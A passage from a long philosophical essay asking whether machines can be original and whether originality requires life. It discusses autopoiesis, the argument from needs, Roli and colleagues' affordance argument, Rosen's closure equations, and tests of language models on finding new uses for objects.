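He answers several objections. The robot depends on deliveries, but people also depend on vitamins their bodies can't make, and sometimes order them online. It replaces parts only occasionally, but in an acidic place it would have to renew its coating constantly. Its parts don't maintain themselves as a person's cells do, but he sees no reason why self-maintenance must happen at several levels at once.

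The reply about vitamins is weaker than the others. A human body takes in vitamins and other small molecules, then builds its own proteins and cells. Schwitzgebel's robot might join three pieces into a leg, but factories make the pieces. The robot would therefore do very little to meet a requirement that a system produce the things that keep it going. Counting the factories as part of the system would mean also counting the people who work in them.

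Xenobots are both designed and made of living cells. American researchers announced the first ones in 2020. A program that imitated evolution tested many body shapes in simulation and kept the ones that moved well. The researchers then built some of the best shapes by hand, using skin and heart muscle cells from frog embryos. The xenobots were less than a millimetre wide and moved by contracting their muscle cells. They could heal cuts, and they lived for about a week on food stored in their cells.

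| Test | Candle flame | Virus outside a cell | Schwitzgebel's robot | Xenobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on energy to exist | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has its own energy supply for what it does | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Builds and maintains its own body | No | No | Disputed, since it installs parts made elsewhere | Yes, through its cells |
| Produces its own parts and boundary | No | No | Disputed, for the same reason | Yes, in each cell |
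| Has closure of constraints | No, since it did not make the wick | No | Hardly | Yes, in each cell |
| Ceases to exist if it stops maintaining itself | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Xenobots are alive by every test in the table, so someone who holds that a thing must be alive to exceed its programming has no reason to exclude them for being artefacts. But the researchers took the cells from a frog and chose only how to arrange them, so any needs the cells have predate the xenobot's design.

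### The argument from needs

Several writers have contributed to an argument that connects originality with being alive. Written out in steps, it runs:

1. To be original, a maker must be something to which things matter.
2. Things matter only to a system with needs.
3. Only a system that must keep itself in existence has needs.
4. Only living things must keep themselves in existence.
5. So only living things can be original.

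Hanne De Jaegher, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, connects originality to mattering. According to the magazine's introduction to her *Information and data will never deliver creativity*, she holds that true creativity arises from things mattering, and that an AI system, which is not alive, neither desires nor needs anything.

The philosopher Hans Jonas connected needs with survival. As Guckelsberger and colleagues explain, Jonas thought that stones and most artefacts can exist without acting, whereas a living thing could cease to exist at any moment and must keep obtaining matter and energy. "The organism has to keep going," he wrote, "because to be going is its very existence." He called this situation "needful freedom". A cell must keep working to survive, but it has some freedom in how it does so.

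Thompson and Di Paolo developed Jonas's idea into a theory of how minds arise from living. Di Paolo noticed that autopoiesis alone cannot explain why some situations are better for an organism than others. A system either maintains itself or it doesn't, so if it can survive in both a sugary place and a less sugary one, autopoiesis alone doesn't explain why it would prefer the sugary one. He therefore added a condition he called adaptivity. An adaptive system can detect when it is nearing the limits of what it can survive and act to move away from them, so situations can be better or worse for it by degrees.

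Jaeger applied these ideas to computers. In his view, an algorithm always pursues goals that somebody else gave it, and it "cannot want or need anything, because it is not alive". He points out that people can store an algorithm, erase it and load it again without affecting how well it works, while a cell must spend energy merely to persist. (With other researchers, he has also argued that only organisms can find new uses for things.)

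Guckelsberger and colleagues use the same ideas to explain how creativity could begin in very simple organisms. No system can have a ready-made response to every danger, so an adaptive system must sometimes respond in a new way. The new response is valuable to the system if it helps the system survive. They call this adaptive creativity. It satisfies the standard definition of creativity, and the value doesn't depend on anyone else's opinion. On this account, even bacteria can be creative. Guckelsberger and colleagues admit they have not explained how to get from there to human art.

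### Being original without caring

The evolved wing is an obvious objection to the first step, because selection produced it without anything caring about it. The proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture is another, if the model that wrote it cared about nothing. Gabora and Bach (2024), in *Building Artificial Intelligence with Creative Agency and Self-hood*, accept that AI is already creative if creativity means making new and useful things. They add that some traditions judge creativity by how the work changes the person who does it, and that this requires a self.

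A defender can reply that the wing and the proof are original but their makers are not. The life-requirement claim is about originality "in the full sense", so products can still be original in a lesser sense, regardless of what made them. This reply is consistent, but if caring makes no difference to the product, someone who wants a proof or a medicine has no reason to prefer an original maker.

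De Jaegher suggests in her essay that caring does affect the product. She describes a radio interview in which Eric de Jong, a Dutch musician who performs as Spinvis, played a Baroque song made by AI and called it generic, a kind of average of all the Baroque music the system had taken in. She thinks creativity is much more like the encounters, accidents and unexpected connections he described in his own life and work. But de Jong also said that people's music is more generic than we like to think. And AlphaGo's move 37 is hard to explain if uncaring makers can produce only averages, since the program had estimated that a human player would hardly ever choose it.

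Still, requiring that things matter to the maker is more plausible than requiring curiosity. Paul MacCready may not have been curious when he built his human-powered aircraft, but he cared about paying his debts. Human creators to whom nothing mattered are hard to find, but that may be only because any such person is hard to find. We can't tell from people alone whether caring is necessary for originality or just always accompanies it in humans.

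### Acquired goals

Together, the second and third steps imply that nothing can matter to a thing that does not have to keep itself in existence. Yet most of what people care about has little to do with survival. A stamp collector does not need a rare stamp to survive, and a parent may die to save a child. People also learn to care about new things from parents, teachers and friends, so it is not obvious why a machine could not do the same through training.

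Defenders of the argument can answer that acquired concerns grow out of older ones. A child learns to care about stamps because she already wants company, praise or something to do, and those wants developed from animal needs. A machine that began with no concerns would have nothing for new ones to grow from. Jaeger similarly explains most cases of self-sacrifice as benefiting an organism's offspring, relatives or others of its kind, though he concedes that human suicide does not fit.

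This answer explains where human concerns came from, but it doesn't show that concerns can have no other origin. A novelist who took a drug that made her body indestructible would no longer need food or shelter, but she would presumably still care about her friends and about finishing her novel. So caring can continue without any struggle to survive. Many religious people believe in a God who loves the world and cannot be destroyed. They may be mistaken, but their belief does not seem contradictory, as it would be if caring required a precarious existence by definition.

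Training might still be too different from upbringing in how it gives a machine its goals. A defender of the argument from needs can say that a trained system only acts as if the result mattered, just as a thermostat acts as if the temperature did. But it is unclear what more a bacterium does when it swims towards sugar. Natural selection shaped this behaviour, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett has argued that human goals derive from natural selection too.

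*Strange (mental) machines* (Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands, 2025) raises a similar objection. If a simple organism judges whether a change is good for it, it must do so by some process. Either that process needs a further judgement to give it meaning, and so on without end, or it is a blind mechanism. If a blind mechanism is enough, it is unclear what the organism has that a machine could not have. The paper also describes researchers who think we only imagine that organisms have purposes, as when we say a virus is looking for a host.

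A defender can reply that survival makes a real difference whether or not anyone is watching, since a bacterium that swims away from food will starve. That is true, but a storm also dies out when it moves over cold water, and nobody thinks this is bad for the storm. The defender therefore has to explain why ceasing to exist is bad for a bacterium but not for a storm. Di Paolo would answer that the bacterium can detect the danger and act to avoid it, but Schwitzgebel's robot also looks for light when its charge is low.

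Xenobots raise a different difficulty, because their cells have needs but their most striking behaviour, moving across a dish, does nothing to meet them. Those needs therefore don't make the movement matter to the xenobot. Similarly, if a computer made of living nerve cells proved a theorem, its cells' need for sugar would not show that the theorem mattered to it. Being alive is at most a necessary condition for caring, and a defender of the argument from needs would still have to explain how the needs of cells become an interest in theorems.

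### Self-maintenance without biological life

Machines like Schwitzgebel's pose a dilemma for the fourth step, the claim that only living things must keep themselves in existence. Suppose engineers improved his robot so that it made all its parts from raw materials and would fall apart if it stopped. If the robot counts as alive, then a thing may still have to be alive to exceed its programming, but that requirement doesn't exclude machines made of metal and plastic. If it doesn't count as alive, then a lifeless thing must keep itself in existence, and the fourth step is false.

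Maturana and Varela would say the robot was alive, since they defined life by how a system is organised, not by what it is made of. Boden might disagree, because she thinks metabolism in the biologist's sense necessarily involves interlocking biochemical processes. But the chemistry doesn't seem to matter to the argument from needs. If the robot really must work to survive, it seems to be in the situation Jonas described.

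Tomczyk thinks that an autonomous system need not be biologically alive. Varela had already extended the idea of autopoiesis to other kinds of self-maintaining system, which he called autonomous. Tomczyk uses three conditions for agency from Xabier Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde. An agent must be a distinct individual, be the source of its own activity, and regulate that activity by norms. Being alive is not one of the conditions. She argues that some groups of people meet all three, as do some systems that consist of a person and a device, although a group is not an organism.

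Her examples are not strong evidence against the fourth step, because they all contain living people. She says these systems meet the conditions because of their living components. She only suggests that a wholly artificial autonomous system, if anyone ever creates one, will function just like a living organism without being alive in the biological sense.

Gabora and Bach suggest that a mind, instead of a body, could be what maintains itself. A person who finds a contradiction in her beliefs, or suffers a blow to her self-image, has a series of thoughts that repair the damage, much as blood clots after a cut. They describe such a mind as an autocatalytic network, whose parts interact to produce new parts that connect the old ones into a whole. They think an AI with this structure could have creative agency, but that no current AI has it. Such an AI would not need to repair its hardware, so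 if they are right, it could have something of its own to protect without metabolising.

None of this helps the case for today's language models much. A model's weights are a file, and the file does nothing to preserve itself. A frozen spore can also be stored, which weakens Jaeger's contrast between storing a program and keeping a cell alive. But a spore contains the machinery it needs to start again, while a model depends on other people's computers and electricity. On this point Jaeger seems to be right about existing systems, even if his claim doesn't hold for every possible machine.

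Some researchers have looked for simple rules that would make an artificial agent act to preserve itself. Guckelsberger and colleagues favour a rule called empowerment, under which an agent acts to maintain its ability to affect what its sensors will detect. A trapped or broken agent loses this ability, so an agent following the rule tends to avoid both conditions. In simulations, such agents adapt to changes in their surroundings. The researchers still chose the rule, so anyone who thinks that an agent's goals must not come from a designer would reject it. However, a biologist who designed a living cell would also have given it the tendency to survive, and Jaeger would presumably not deny that the cell had needs.

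### Networks that can harm their own learning

If needs matter for originality, artificial systems with something like needs might adapt better than those without. Researchers have built such systems to find out. In simulations by Di Paolo (2000), robots that moved towards light recovered this ability after he swapped their left and right sensors. But Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, object that in earlier work of this kind the designers merely programmed the system to keep certain numbers within a range, and that nothing the system did could damage its ability to function.

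Man and colleagues set out to build a network that could damage itself. Its task was to recognise handwritten digits. The digits 0 to 4 lowered its learning rate, and the digits 5 to 9 raised it. The learning rate sets how far each round of training moves the weights. In the one-weight example at the beginning, a tenth of the learning rate would have moved w from 1 to 1.16 instead of to 2.6.

At intervals, such as every hundred images, the network could accept or reject the effect of a digit. Suppose its learning rate was 0.005 and it classified the next image as a 7, which would raise the rate to 0.0055. It would train one copy of itself on the last hundred images at each rate, then compare how well the two copies classified those images. If the copy with the higher rate did better, the network adopted that rate. The idea was that a network that misread digits would also misjudge their effects,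 and so might harm its own ability to learn.

The researchers then made the task unstable by repeatedly picking two digits at random and swapping their labels. After one swap, the correct answer for every picture of a 0 might be "nine", and for every picture of a 9, "zero". They compared the network with one whose learning rate never changed and one whose rate changed at random, running each 20 times. They repeated the experiment with pictures of clothes.

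When the labels were stable, the network with a constant learning rate did best, though the self-regulating network was only slightly worse for up to about ten swaps per pass through the images. At 500 swaps per pass, or one for every hundred images, the constant network fell almost to the level of guessing. The self-regulating network kept improving because it had raised its learning rate, which let it drop old labels and learn new ones more quickly. When stable and unstable periods alternated, it raised its rate during the unstable ones but was slow to lower it afterwards, which may have made it less accurate in the stable periods.

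The results show that a network can cope better with rapid change if it adjusts how fast it learns, but they are much weaker evidence that need contributed to the improvement. In the published pseudocode, the effect of an image depends on how the network classifies the digit, not on the actual digit. If the network misreads a 2 as a 7, it tests a higher learning rate, and if it accepts, it gets exactly the rate it tested. A misreading therefore cannot cause an unexpected harmful effect, which was supposed to be the source of the network's vulnerability.

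The test on recent images may have produced most of the benefit by itself. A network that chose at random whether to try a higher or lower rate, then ran the same test, would have been a useful comparison. The network whose rate changed at random doesn't rule out this explanation if, as seems likely, it had no such test. Man and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not compare their network with Adam, a standard method for adjusting the size of training steps, and that they used only two sets of fairly simple images.

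Even if vulnerability did help, the network would not be precarious in Jonas's sense. If its learning rate fell to zero, it would stop learning, but its weights would remain in memory and it could still classify images. The researchers also chose accuracy as the standard for accepting a new rate. And a network that gets better at relearning swapped labels is getting better at adapting, which is at best a small part of being original.

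### Seth's claim about consciousness

The argument from needs is easy to confuse with a claim by the neuroscientist Anil Seth. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) argues that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He emphasises that a brain has no sharp division between hardware and software, and that a neuron constantly works to keep itself alive. His reasons overlap with those behind the argument from needs, since he also quotes Jonas and connects feelings with the body's regulation of its own condition.

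Seth's conclusion in his essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) is about experience. He describes intelligence as mainly about doing things and consciousness as mainly about being. He thinks it is reasonable to credit AI systems with some form of intelligence, because they plainly do things. A computer that simulates a chess player does play a kind of chess, even though simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. Seth leaves open whether some forms of intelligence might be possible only in living things.

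Seth's view faces an objection like the one about self-repairing robots. Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If so, a machine could have them without being alive, and Seth would have to name another property of life that consciousness depends on.

Seth's claim supports the view that a thing must be alive to exceed its programming only if originality requires consciousness. Someone could agree with him that no computer is conscious and still credit a computer with an original proof. The argument from needs does not assume that originality requires consciousness. Someone could think that a bacterium needs sugar without thinking that it feels hungry, and Jaeger thinks that a single cell has goals and a point of view of its own but no mental representations.

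## The argument that only organisms can find new uses for things

If a single cell has goals of its own, they might let it do something a computer can't. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue that only organisms can find new uses for things, while a computer can find only the uses its program and data already contain. They combine the design-limit claim with the life-requirement claim by arguing that because a computer isn't alive, it can't go beyond what its makers put in.

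The argument uses the idea of affordances, which the psychologist James Gibson introduced in 1966. An affordance is something that an object or situation allows a particular agent to do. A flight of steps affords climbing to an adult but not to a newborn baby, so what a thing affords depends on the agent as well as the thing.

### The engine block and the coconut

Their main example is an engine block, the heavy metal casting at the centre of a car engine. Its makers meant it to help drive a car. But it could also serve as the chassis of a tractor or as a paperweight, its cylinders could hold bottles of wine, and someone could crack coconuts on one of its corners. The argument that Roli and colleagues build on this example has five steps:

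1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance.
2. Nobody can deduce one use of an object from another.
3. An algorithm can reach only what follows from categories fixed beforehand.
4. So an algorithm can't find a use that its categories don't already contain.
5. Organisms do find such uses, so they can do something that no algorithm can.

The first step is the claim that an object has an indefinite number of uses, not an infinite number, because its uses depend on people's goals, what they can do and what else is available, all of which keep changing. For example, someone might plug a leaking ceiling by wrapping a cork in a waxy rag, pushing it into the hole and taping it in place. Before the leak, nobody would have listed "ceiling plug" among the uses of a cork.

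The second step is true because different uses depend on different properties. A paperweight only has to be heavy, so knowing that an engine block makes a good one isn't enough to infer that it can also crack coconuts.

Roli and colleagues define an algorithm as any procedure a computer can carry out. They think every program needs definitions of the objects, properties and operations it will work with, which they call its ontology. They compare this to a box of Lego. The bricks fit together in a huge number of ways, but the makers have already fixed their shapes and how they connect. A child with a knife and sticky tape can cut and join the bricks however she likes, and nobody can say in advance what the pieces will be.

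The argument rests on the idea that an algorithm wants nothing. Because an organism is trying to get food, it notices that a corner is useful, whereas to an algorithm "everything and nothing is relevant at the same time." Roli and colleagues think that crows and chimpanzees are good at finding new uses and that even bacteria must be able to do it a little. They don't apply the argument to everything people make, since they allow that a robot built from living cells might be an exception.

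### Lists and procedures

The first step seems true, but it supports the fourth less than one might expect. Nobody can list all the sentences of English either, because there is no longest one, but two rules can produce endlessly many of them. Under the first rule, "the dog barked" is a sentence. Under the second, putting "Ann thinks that" in front of a sentence makes another sentence. With ten names to choose from instead of one, the rules give 10²⁰ sentences in which "thinks that" appears twenty times. A computer could produce any of these when needed, though nobody has written them all down.

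Roli and colleagues could answer that no fixed rules generate uses as a grammar generates sentences. But anyone who discovers a use can describe it in a string of letters and spaces. A computer can print every such string in order of length, and "crack the coconut on a corner of the engine block" will eventually be among them. There are about 10⁷⁰ strings of that length, so the search is hopeless in practice, but it shows that a procedure can produce a use that is missing from every list of uses. The hard part is choosing among the strings, as Ashby said about new ideas in general.

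To choose between uses, a computer needs a way to tell good ones from bad ones, and Roli and colleagues can again object that it wants nothing. But a person who wants coconuts opened can give a robot that goal, and the robot can check whether a coconut is open without wanting it to be. A new use is a new means to a goal, so a machine might find new uses for things even if it can never have goals of its own and works only toward those people give it.

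The second step is also true, but a program doesn't have to deduce the coconut use from the paperweight use. It can start from the block's properties. Roli and colleagues accept that a planning program could find the coconut use if it had three things: a list of the block's properties that included hard, sharp corners; a rule that hitting a breakable thing on such a corner breaks it; and the fact that coconuts are breakable. None of these is about using an engine block on a coconut. The rule is so general that a program with data on a thousand hard-cornered objects and a thousand breakable ones could derive a million uses from it.

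### What counts as already there

Roli and colleagues would say that such a program discovers nothing, because the use was implicit in its ontology from the start. A deep-learning system, which learns through many layers of adjustable weights, can find patterns that nobody described to it. Roli and colleagues answer this objection in the same way, saying that the system's training and algorithm fix its ontology implicitly and that designers choose the score it has to improve. Jaeger later made the point more strongly, writing that the correlations such a system finds are "fully precoded in the data".

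By this standard, no machine's success could count against the third step, because the word "implicit", like Samuel's phrase "put in", can be applied to any result after the fact. The elbow-walking robot found a use for elbows that surprised its makers, but that use could still be called implicit because the laws of the simulation allowed it.

A claim can be reasonable even if no experiment could refute it. Mathematicians have proved that certain tasks are impossible for any computer, and nobody expects a clever machine to overturn the proofs. But anyone who makes the argument must then show that organisms do better by the same standard, and this is its weakest point. The first person to crack a coconut on an engine block presumably knew that the block was hard, that it had corners and that coconuts break. Her idea was implicit in what she knew, just as the planning program's was.

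One could reply that a person isn't confined to a fixed set of categories, but the strength of this reply depends on how basic the categories are. A computer with a camera may have no fixed categories except the brightness and colour of each dot in an image, and dots can make up a picture of anything visible. Human eyes have only a few kinds of light-sensitive cell, and this doesn't stop people from noticing a sharp corner. The network that learned to track approval in reviews shows that trained networks also aren't confined to the higher-level categories, such as "tool" and "paperweight", that their designers supplied.

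Roli and colleagues also say that an AI system's inputs entirely determine its outputs, whereas an organism acts partly from an internal organisation shaped by its history. But a network's weights are also shaped by its history of training, so two networks with different histories can answer the same question differently. Roli and colleagues could reply that the weights came from earlier inputs, but what a crow has learned also came largely from earlier inputs.

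Their remaining argument for the difference rests on insight. They quote Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, describing his work as stumbling around a dark room, bumping into furniture, until he found the light switch. They also describe a number puzzle that one of them found in a mathematics department's coffee room. The solution is to count the closed loops in the digits. In a puzzle of this kind, 8809 would give 6, because each 8 has two loops and the 0 and the 9 have one each. Anyone who treats the digits only as quantities will look for a very complicated formula.

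Roli and colleagues assert that insight is not algorithmic, but they don't show that it couldn't be. The puzzle illustrates changing how one looks at a thing, and Wiles's description will be familiar to many people who have solved hard problems. But he was describing how discovery feels, and a sudden answer could come from a long calculation in the brain that the person isn't aware of.

### A robot with one tool

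Roli and colleagues apply their argument even to robots, which can learn from bumping into things as well as from data. They imagine a robot that has to open coconuts and has no tool except an engine block. By moving at random, it might hit the block and record that it is hard and sharp, or it might push the block to the left. They ask how the robot could know that hardness will help with the coconut and that moving the block left won't. If the solution takes several steps, and none of them can be deduced from the others, the robot has no sign that it is getting closer until the coconut opens, so it would have to rely on blind luck.

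Engineers who train language models know this difficulty well. Rewarding partial success sometimes helps them, and a robot could likewise treat a dent in the shell as partial success. It could also handle thousands of objects beforehand, learn to predict what happens when hard things hit brittle ones, and try out its options in simulation before touching the block.

A chimpanzee too has to single out hardness from everything else it could notice about the block, and Roli and colleagues don't explain how it does so. They call the process semiosis, or the making of meaning, but this mostly describes what the chimpanzee achieves. Until somebody explains how the process works, we can't tell whether a robot could do it too.

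They take seriously the objection that nobody may be able to tell real agency from a sophisticated imitation by watching. They reply that their theory of agency explains how organisms maintain and repair themselves as well as how they behave. This is a good reason to think that organisms and computers are organised differently, but it isn't evidence that the difference affects which of them can find a use for an engine block.

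### Rosen's circle

Roli and colleagues find support in the work of Robert Rosen, a theoretical biologist who began arguing in the 1950s that what organisms do is not entirely algorithmic. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, explain his reasoning with three equations. The first describes metabolism:

B = f(A)

A stands for the food and energy that a cell takes in, f for roughly the enzymes and membrane that transform them, and B for the resulting network of chemicals. But enzymes wear out, so something has to make f. Rosen called this repair:

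f = Φ(B)

Something must then make Φ, and something else must make that, apparently without end. Rosen's solution was to let B do the job:

Φ = B(f)

The system now makes everything that does the making. Rosen called such a system "closed to efficient causation", where an efficient cause is whatever turns a material into a result. This property is close to the closure of constraints that Jaeger finds in a cell. The third equation is the least secure because, according to *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017), it doesn't follow from the rest of Rosen's scheme, and we should treat it as an assumption about living things.

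Most readers have understood Rosen to conclude in his 1991 book *Life Itself* that a system closed in this way has no complete computable model. *Closing the Loop* (2024) points out that the book never uses the word "computable" and refers instead to machines, mechanisms and simulation. This is one reason people still disagree about what he proved.

The strange thing about the equations is that each symbol has to play several parts. The f that transforms A is also the result of Φ and the material for B. Mossio and colleagues therefore rewrote the equations in the lambda calculus, a notation in which any expression can be a function, an input or a result. It can express everything that a computer can calculate. Putting the first and third equations into the second leaves one equation with f on both sides:

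f = [f(A)(f)](f(A))

The lambda calculus has an operator, Y, that solves any equation of the form f = M(f), because YM = M(YM) for every M. So despite Rosen's circle, the system can be written as a program, which is what Mossio and colleagues set out to show.

It is less clear that the program does anything lifelike. For this equation, Y gives an expression that a computer can expand forever without reaching a result. In another solution, which finishes at once, A, B, f and Φ are all the function that returns its input unchanged. Then f(A) is B, Φ(B) is f and B(f) is Φ, as the equations require. Since nobody would call this function alive, the equations must leave out something important about organisms. Mossio and colleagues also suspect that closure doesn't capture everything about living things, and allow that a fuller definition might create obstacles to computing.

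They also concede that life isn't computable in Rosen's sense. For him, a true model of an organism must have the same pattern of efficient causes as the organism. A Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, has only one such cause, the head that reads and writes its symbols, and no Turing machine builds its own head. A simulation turns the organism's machinery into data, and they claim only that a computer can simulate closure.

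A simulation can also avoid the apparent paradox by working through the circle one step at a time. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) suggests that a system that refers to itself is referring to itself at another moment, much as today's enzymes help to make tomorrow's. *Rosen's (M,R) system in process algebra* reports a simulation based directly on Rosen's diagram. In some runs the system reached a steady state, and in others it was active for a while and then became inactive. Because the program involved chance, the same settings occasionally produced both outcomes.

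*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends Rosen by arguing that closure is all or nothing. On this view, adding mechanical parts to a machine makes it more complex but never brings it closer to being closed, just as a series of short straight lines can approach a curve without becoming one. But adding parts can still produce something that is all or nothing. A line of people holding hands is not a partly closed ring, yet it becomes a ring when the two at the ends join hands. And unless life has always existed, chemicals that weren't part of any closed system must once have formed one.

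Even if Rosen was right, his result wouldn't settle the coconut example. Roli and colleagues take him to mean that any given model will miss some things an organism might do, but they accept that algorithms can reproduce much of what organisms do and that people can always extend a model to include what it missed. They would still have to show that no algorithm can find new uses for things, because a robot doesn't have to be a complete model of a crow to do one of the things crows do.

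### Testing machines on new uses

Experiments can at least show how well existing machines find unusual uses for things. In 2023 Yiu and colleagues gave people and language models problems such as drawing a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. The ruler is the object most associated with a compass, but the teapot is the only one that helps. Children and adults both did better than GPT-4, and Yiu and colleagues suggested that learning from text might not be enough for this kind of innovation. In *Reasoning about Affordances*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) point out that the gap between adults and children was larger than the gap between children and GPT-4, and that nobody had concluded that children can't innovate.

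Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new problems, so that models could not have memorised the answers. Each problem asked for a substitute for a missing tool and gave four options, of which one was suitable, one was irrelevant and two were objects that people associate with the tool. For sweeping a floor without a broom, for example, the right choice was a wig, and the objects associated with a broom were a bucket and laundry detergent. A second experiment added versions with nine options or with pictures instead of words.

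| Test | Options | People | Best model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yiu and colleagues, 2023 | 3 | Adults 95.7%, children 85.2% | GPT-4, 75.9% |
| Gjerde and colleagues, first experiment | 4 | 85.8% | GPT-4o with step-by-step prompting, 85% |
| Second experiment, in words | 4 | 88.2% | GPT-4o with step-by-step prompting, 86% |
| Second experiment, more options | 9 | 79.1% | GPT-4o, 71% |
| Second experiment, in pictures | 4 | 85.3% | GPT-4o, 83.3% |

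In the first experiment, GPT-4o scored within a point of 100 human participants when it was told to assess each object before choosing. When it could reply only with an object's name, it scored at least 12 points below them. The older GPT-3.5 did far worse. It rejected a swimming cap for carrying water because swimming caps keep water out, whereas GPT-4o wrote in its answers that an upturned cap would hold water.

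Both models did very badly on one problem, cutting a cucumber into cubes without a knife. The answer was to use a ruler, which 80% of people got. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that, without having handled such things, it may be hard to know that a ruler is thin and hard enough to cut soft food. If so, the models lacked experience of handling objects, which a robot could gain without being alive.

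The models look less capable in a much larger test, *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used GPT-5.2 to describe about 4,000 household objects, their parts and what each part could do. They then started from unusual uses and generated a situation that called for each one. This produced some 14,000 problems, in which a model receives a set of objects with descriptions of their parts and has to choose an object and one of its parts, then explain how to use it.

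On average, the ten models chose the right object 51% of the time, but the right object and the right part only 19% of the time. The best model, Qwen3-32B, got both right 26% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 18% of the time. Even when models chose the right part, another model grading their explanations gave lower marks for correct use of the part's physical properties than for proposing a workable action. Rare uses were harder than common ones. Scores fell sharply when models had to request each object's description instead of receiving them all at once, because most models looked at only a few objects before answering.

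The scores are low partly because the marking is strict. Each problem has one correct part, which GPT-5.2 supplied and a language model checked against the alternatives. In one illustration of the test, the sharp tip of a key opens a sealed box. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same example, but there the key's serrated edge cuts the tape. Both would probably work, but a model that chose the one not marked correct would get no credit for the part.

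That second paper describes a version of the test with pictures, on which even the strongest models scored below 25%. The researchers then trained some open models on other, similar problems, with examples of how an object's properties make certain uses possible. In the best case, this more than doubled the score. A weakness that training reduces so quickly looks more like missing knowledge or poor search habits than a limit on what algorithms can do.

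All these tests supply a fixed set of objects, which greatly limits what they can show about the argument. A person or another model had already thought of using a wig as a broom before it appeared among the options. The model being tested had to recognise that the idea was good, whereas Roli and colleagues are mainly concerned with how new uses are thought of in the first place.

Qian and colleagues also ran a small, more open trial. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 100 everyday problems, such as getting debris out of a deep pool with a short skimmer, a broken pool noodle, leaky goggles and long tongs, and let it write its own solutions. GPT-5.2 rated their feasibility at about 3.4 out of 5. GPT-4.1-mini had to work out the method itself, but the problems still named the tools. A better test of the argument would put a robot in an ordinary shed with a problem and no list of tools, and let it try things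 until something worked.

### Evolution in software

Roli and colleagues also think evolution keeps producing new forms because organisms find new opportunities in their surroundings and pass on the habits or traits that exploit them. They conclude that if software can't find new opportunities, evolution inside a computer must eventually run out of novelty.

Researchers in artificial life have been trying for decades to build software that keeps producing new forms, a goal they call open-ended evolution. Tom Ray's program Tierra contained self-copying strings of code, and a later program, Avida, gave its digital organisms a simple metabolism. Some of Avida's organisms evolved to feed off others. But Roli and colleagues report that every such simulation so far has got stuck at some level of complexity. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) makes the weaker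 claim that most artificial systems reach a plateau. The difference matters because a single system that kept producing new forms would refute the claim that all of them must stop.

Avida supports Roli and colleagues' argument well, because its organisms can switch to a "new" food only because the programmers had already labelled it as food. However, this may be a fault in Avida's rules rather than in algorithms generally. A simulation could instead have an artificial chemistry in which nothing is labelled "food", and whether a substance nourishes a creature depends on how the two react. Small simulated worlds may also have plateaued for the more ordinary reason that they had too little of what open-ended evolution needs. According to earlier work cited in *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes*, this includes a very large range of possible states, interactions between species, and organisation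 at several levels.

Newer systems start with much richer material. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world of language-model agents that have no preset objectives and decide for themselves what to do. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its own code over 80 rounds. Neither is a clear counterexample, because 80 rounds is a very short history and a critic can say that agents built on language models get their new ideas from the people who wrote the training text.

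It is also hard to say what would be a clear counterexample. *TerraLingua* notes that most definitions of open-endedness require researchers to choose in advance what to measure, although an open-ended system should produce kinds of novelty that nobody anticipated. And no finite run can rule out that the system will later stall. The same is true of life on Earth, which *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) calls only "effectively open-ended" on geological timescales.

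A computer that receives no outside input does have a definite limit. With N bits of memory it has at most 2ᴺ possible states, so if it follows fixed rules it must eventually repeat itself. But for one gigabyte, 2ᴺ has about 2.4 billion digits, which is more steps than any simulation will ever run. So this limit can't be what stopped Tierra or Avida.

Denying that something is new because it was "implicit in the premises" is as awkward for natural evolution as it is for a planning program. Oxygen poisoned many early microbes, but some of their descendants began to use it to get far more energy from food, which opened up many possibilities for later life. The chemistry that makes oxygen useful was the same before any organism used it. If breathing oxygen was new even though the laws of physics had always allowed it, then something that evolves in a simulation can be new even though the simulation's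 rules had always allowed it.

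## Whether human beings are an exception

We can make the same comparison with people. A composer's new tune was always compatible with the laws of physics, and her ability to write it came from her genes, her teachers and the music she grew up with. If a machine can't be original because its abilities came from outside it, it is hard to see how she can be. Written out, this parity argument runs:

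1. A machine's abilities come entirely from things it did not choose, such as its design and its training data.
2. A person's abilities also come entirely from things she did not choose, such as her genes, upbringing and culture.
3. So if this prevents a machine from being original, it prevents people from being original too.
4. But some people are original.
5. So this does not prevent a machine from being original.

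People choose many of their influences, but they do so with tastes and a character they already have. A teenager who decides to learn the violin, for example, may have chosen some of her tastes. If so, she chose them with earlier ones, and this goes back to when she was a baby and had chosen nothing. Machines can also affect what they learn from, as AlphaZero did by playing the games it trained on.

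The argument only removes one reason for denying that any machine is original. It doesn't show that one is. Someone could also avoid the conclusion by saying that nobody has ever been original, but then unoriginality would not be unique to machines. Most people who think machines can't be original would rather name a difference between machines and people.

In his 1950 paper, Turing had trouble defining "machine" in a way that allowed every kind of engineering but excluded "men born in the usual manner." He also wanted to include machines built largely by experiment, whose builders therefore can't properly describe how they work. He noted that biologists might one day grow a whole person from a single skin cell, and doubted that we would call this building a thinking machine. In the end he considered only digital computers.

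### A robot that guards a sleeper

An obvious difference is that engineers designed the machine, whereas nobody designed the composer, unless a god did. This would matter if a designed thing could have only its designer's purposes. The philosopher John Searle held a similar view about intentionality, the property of being about something, as a thought may be about a horse. He thought that words and machines have intentionality only because people use them in certain ways, but that human thoughts have it in their own right.

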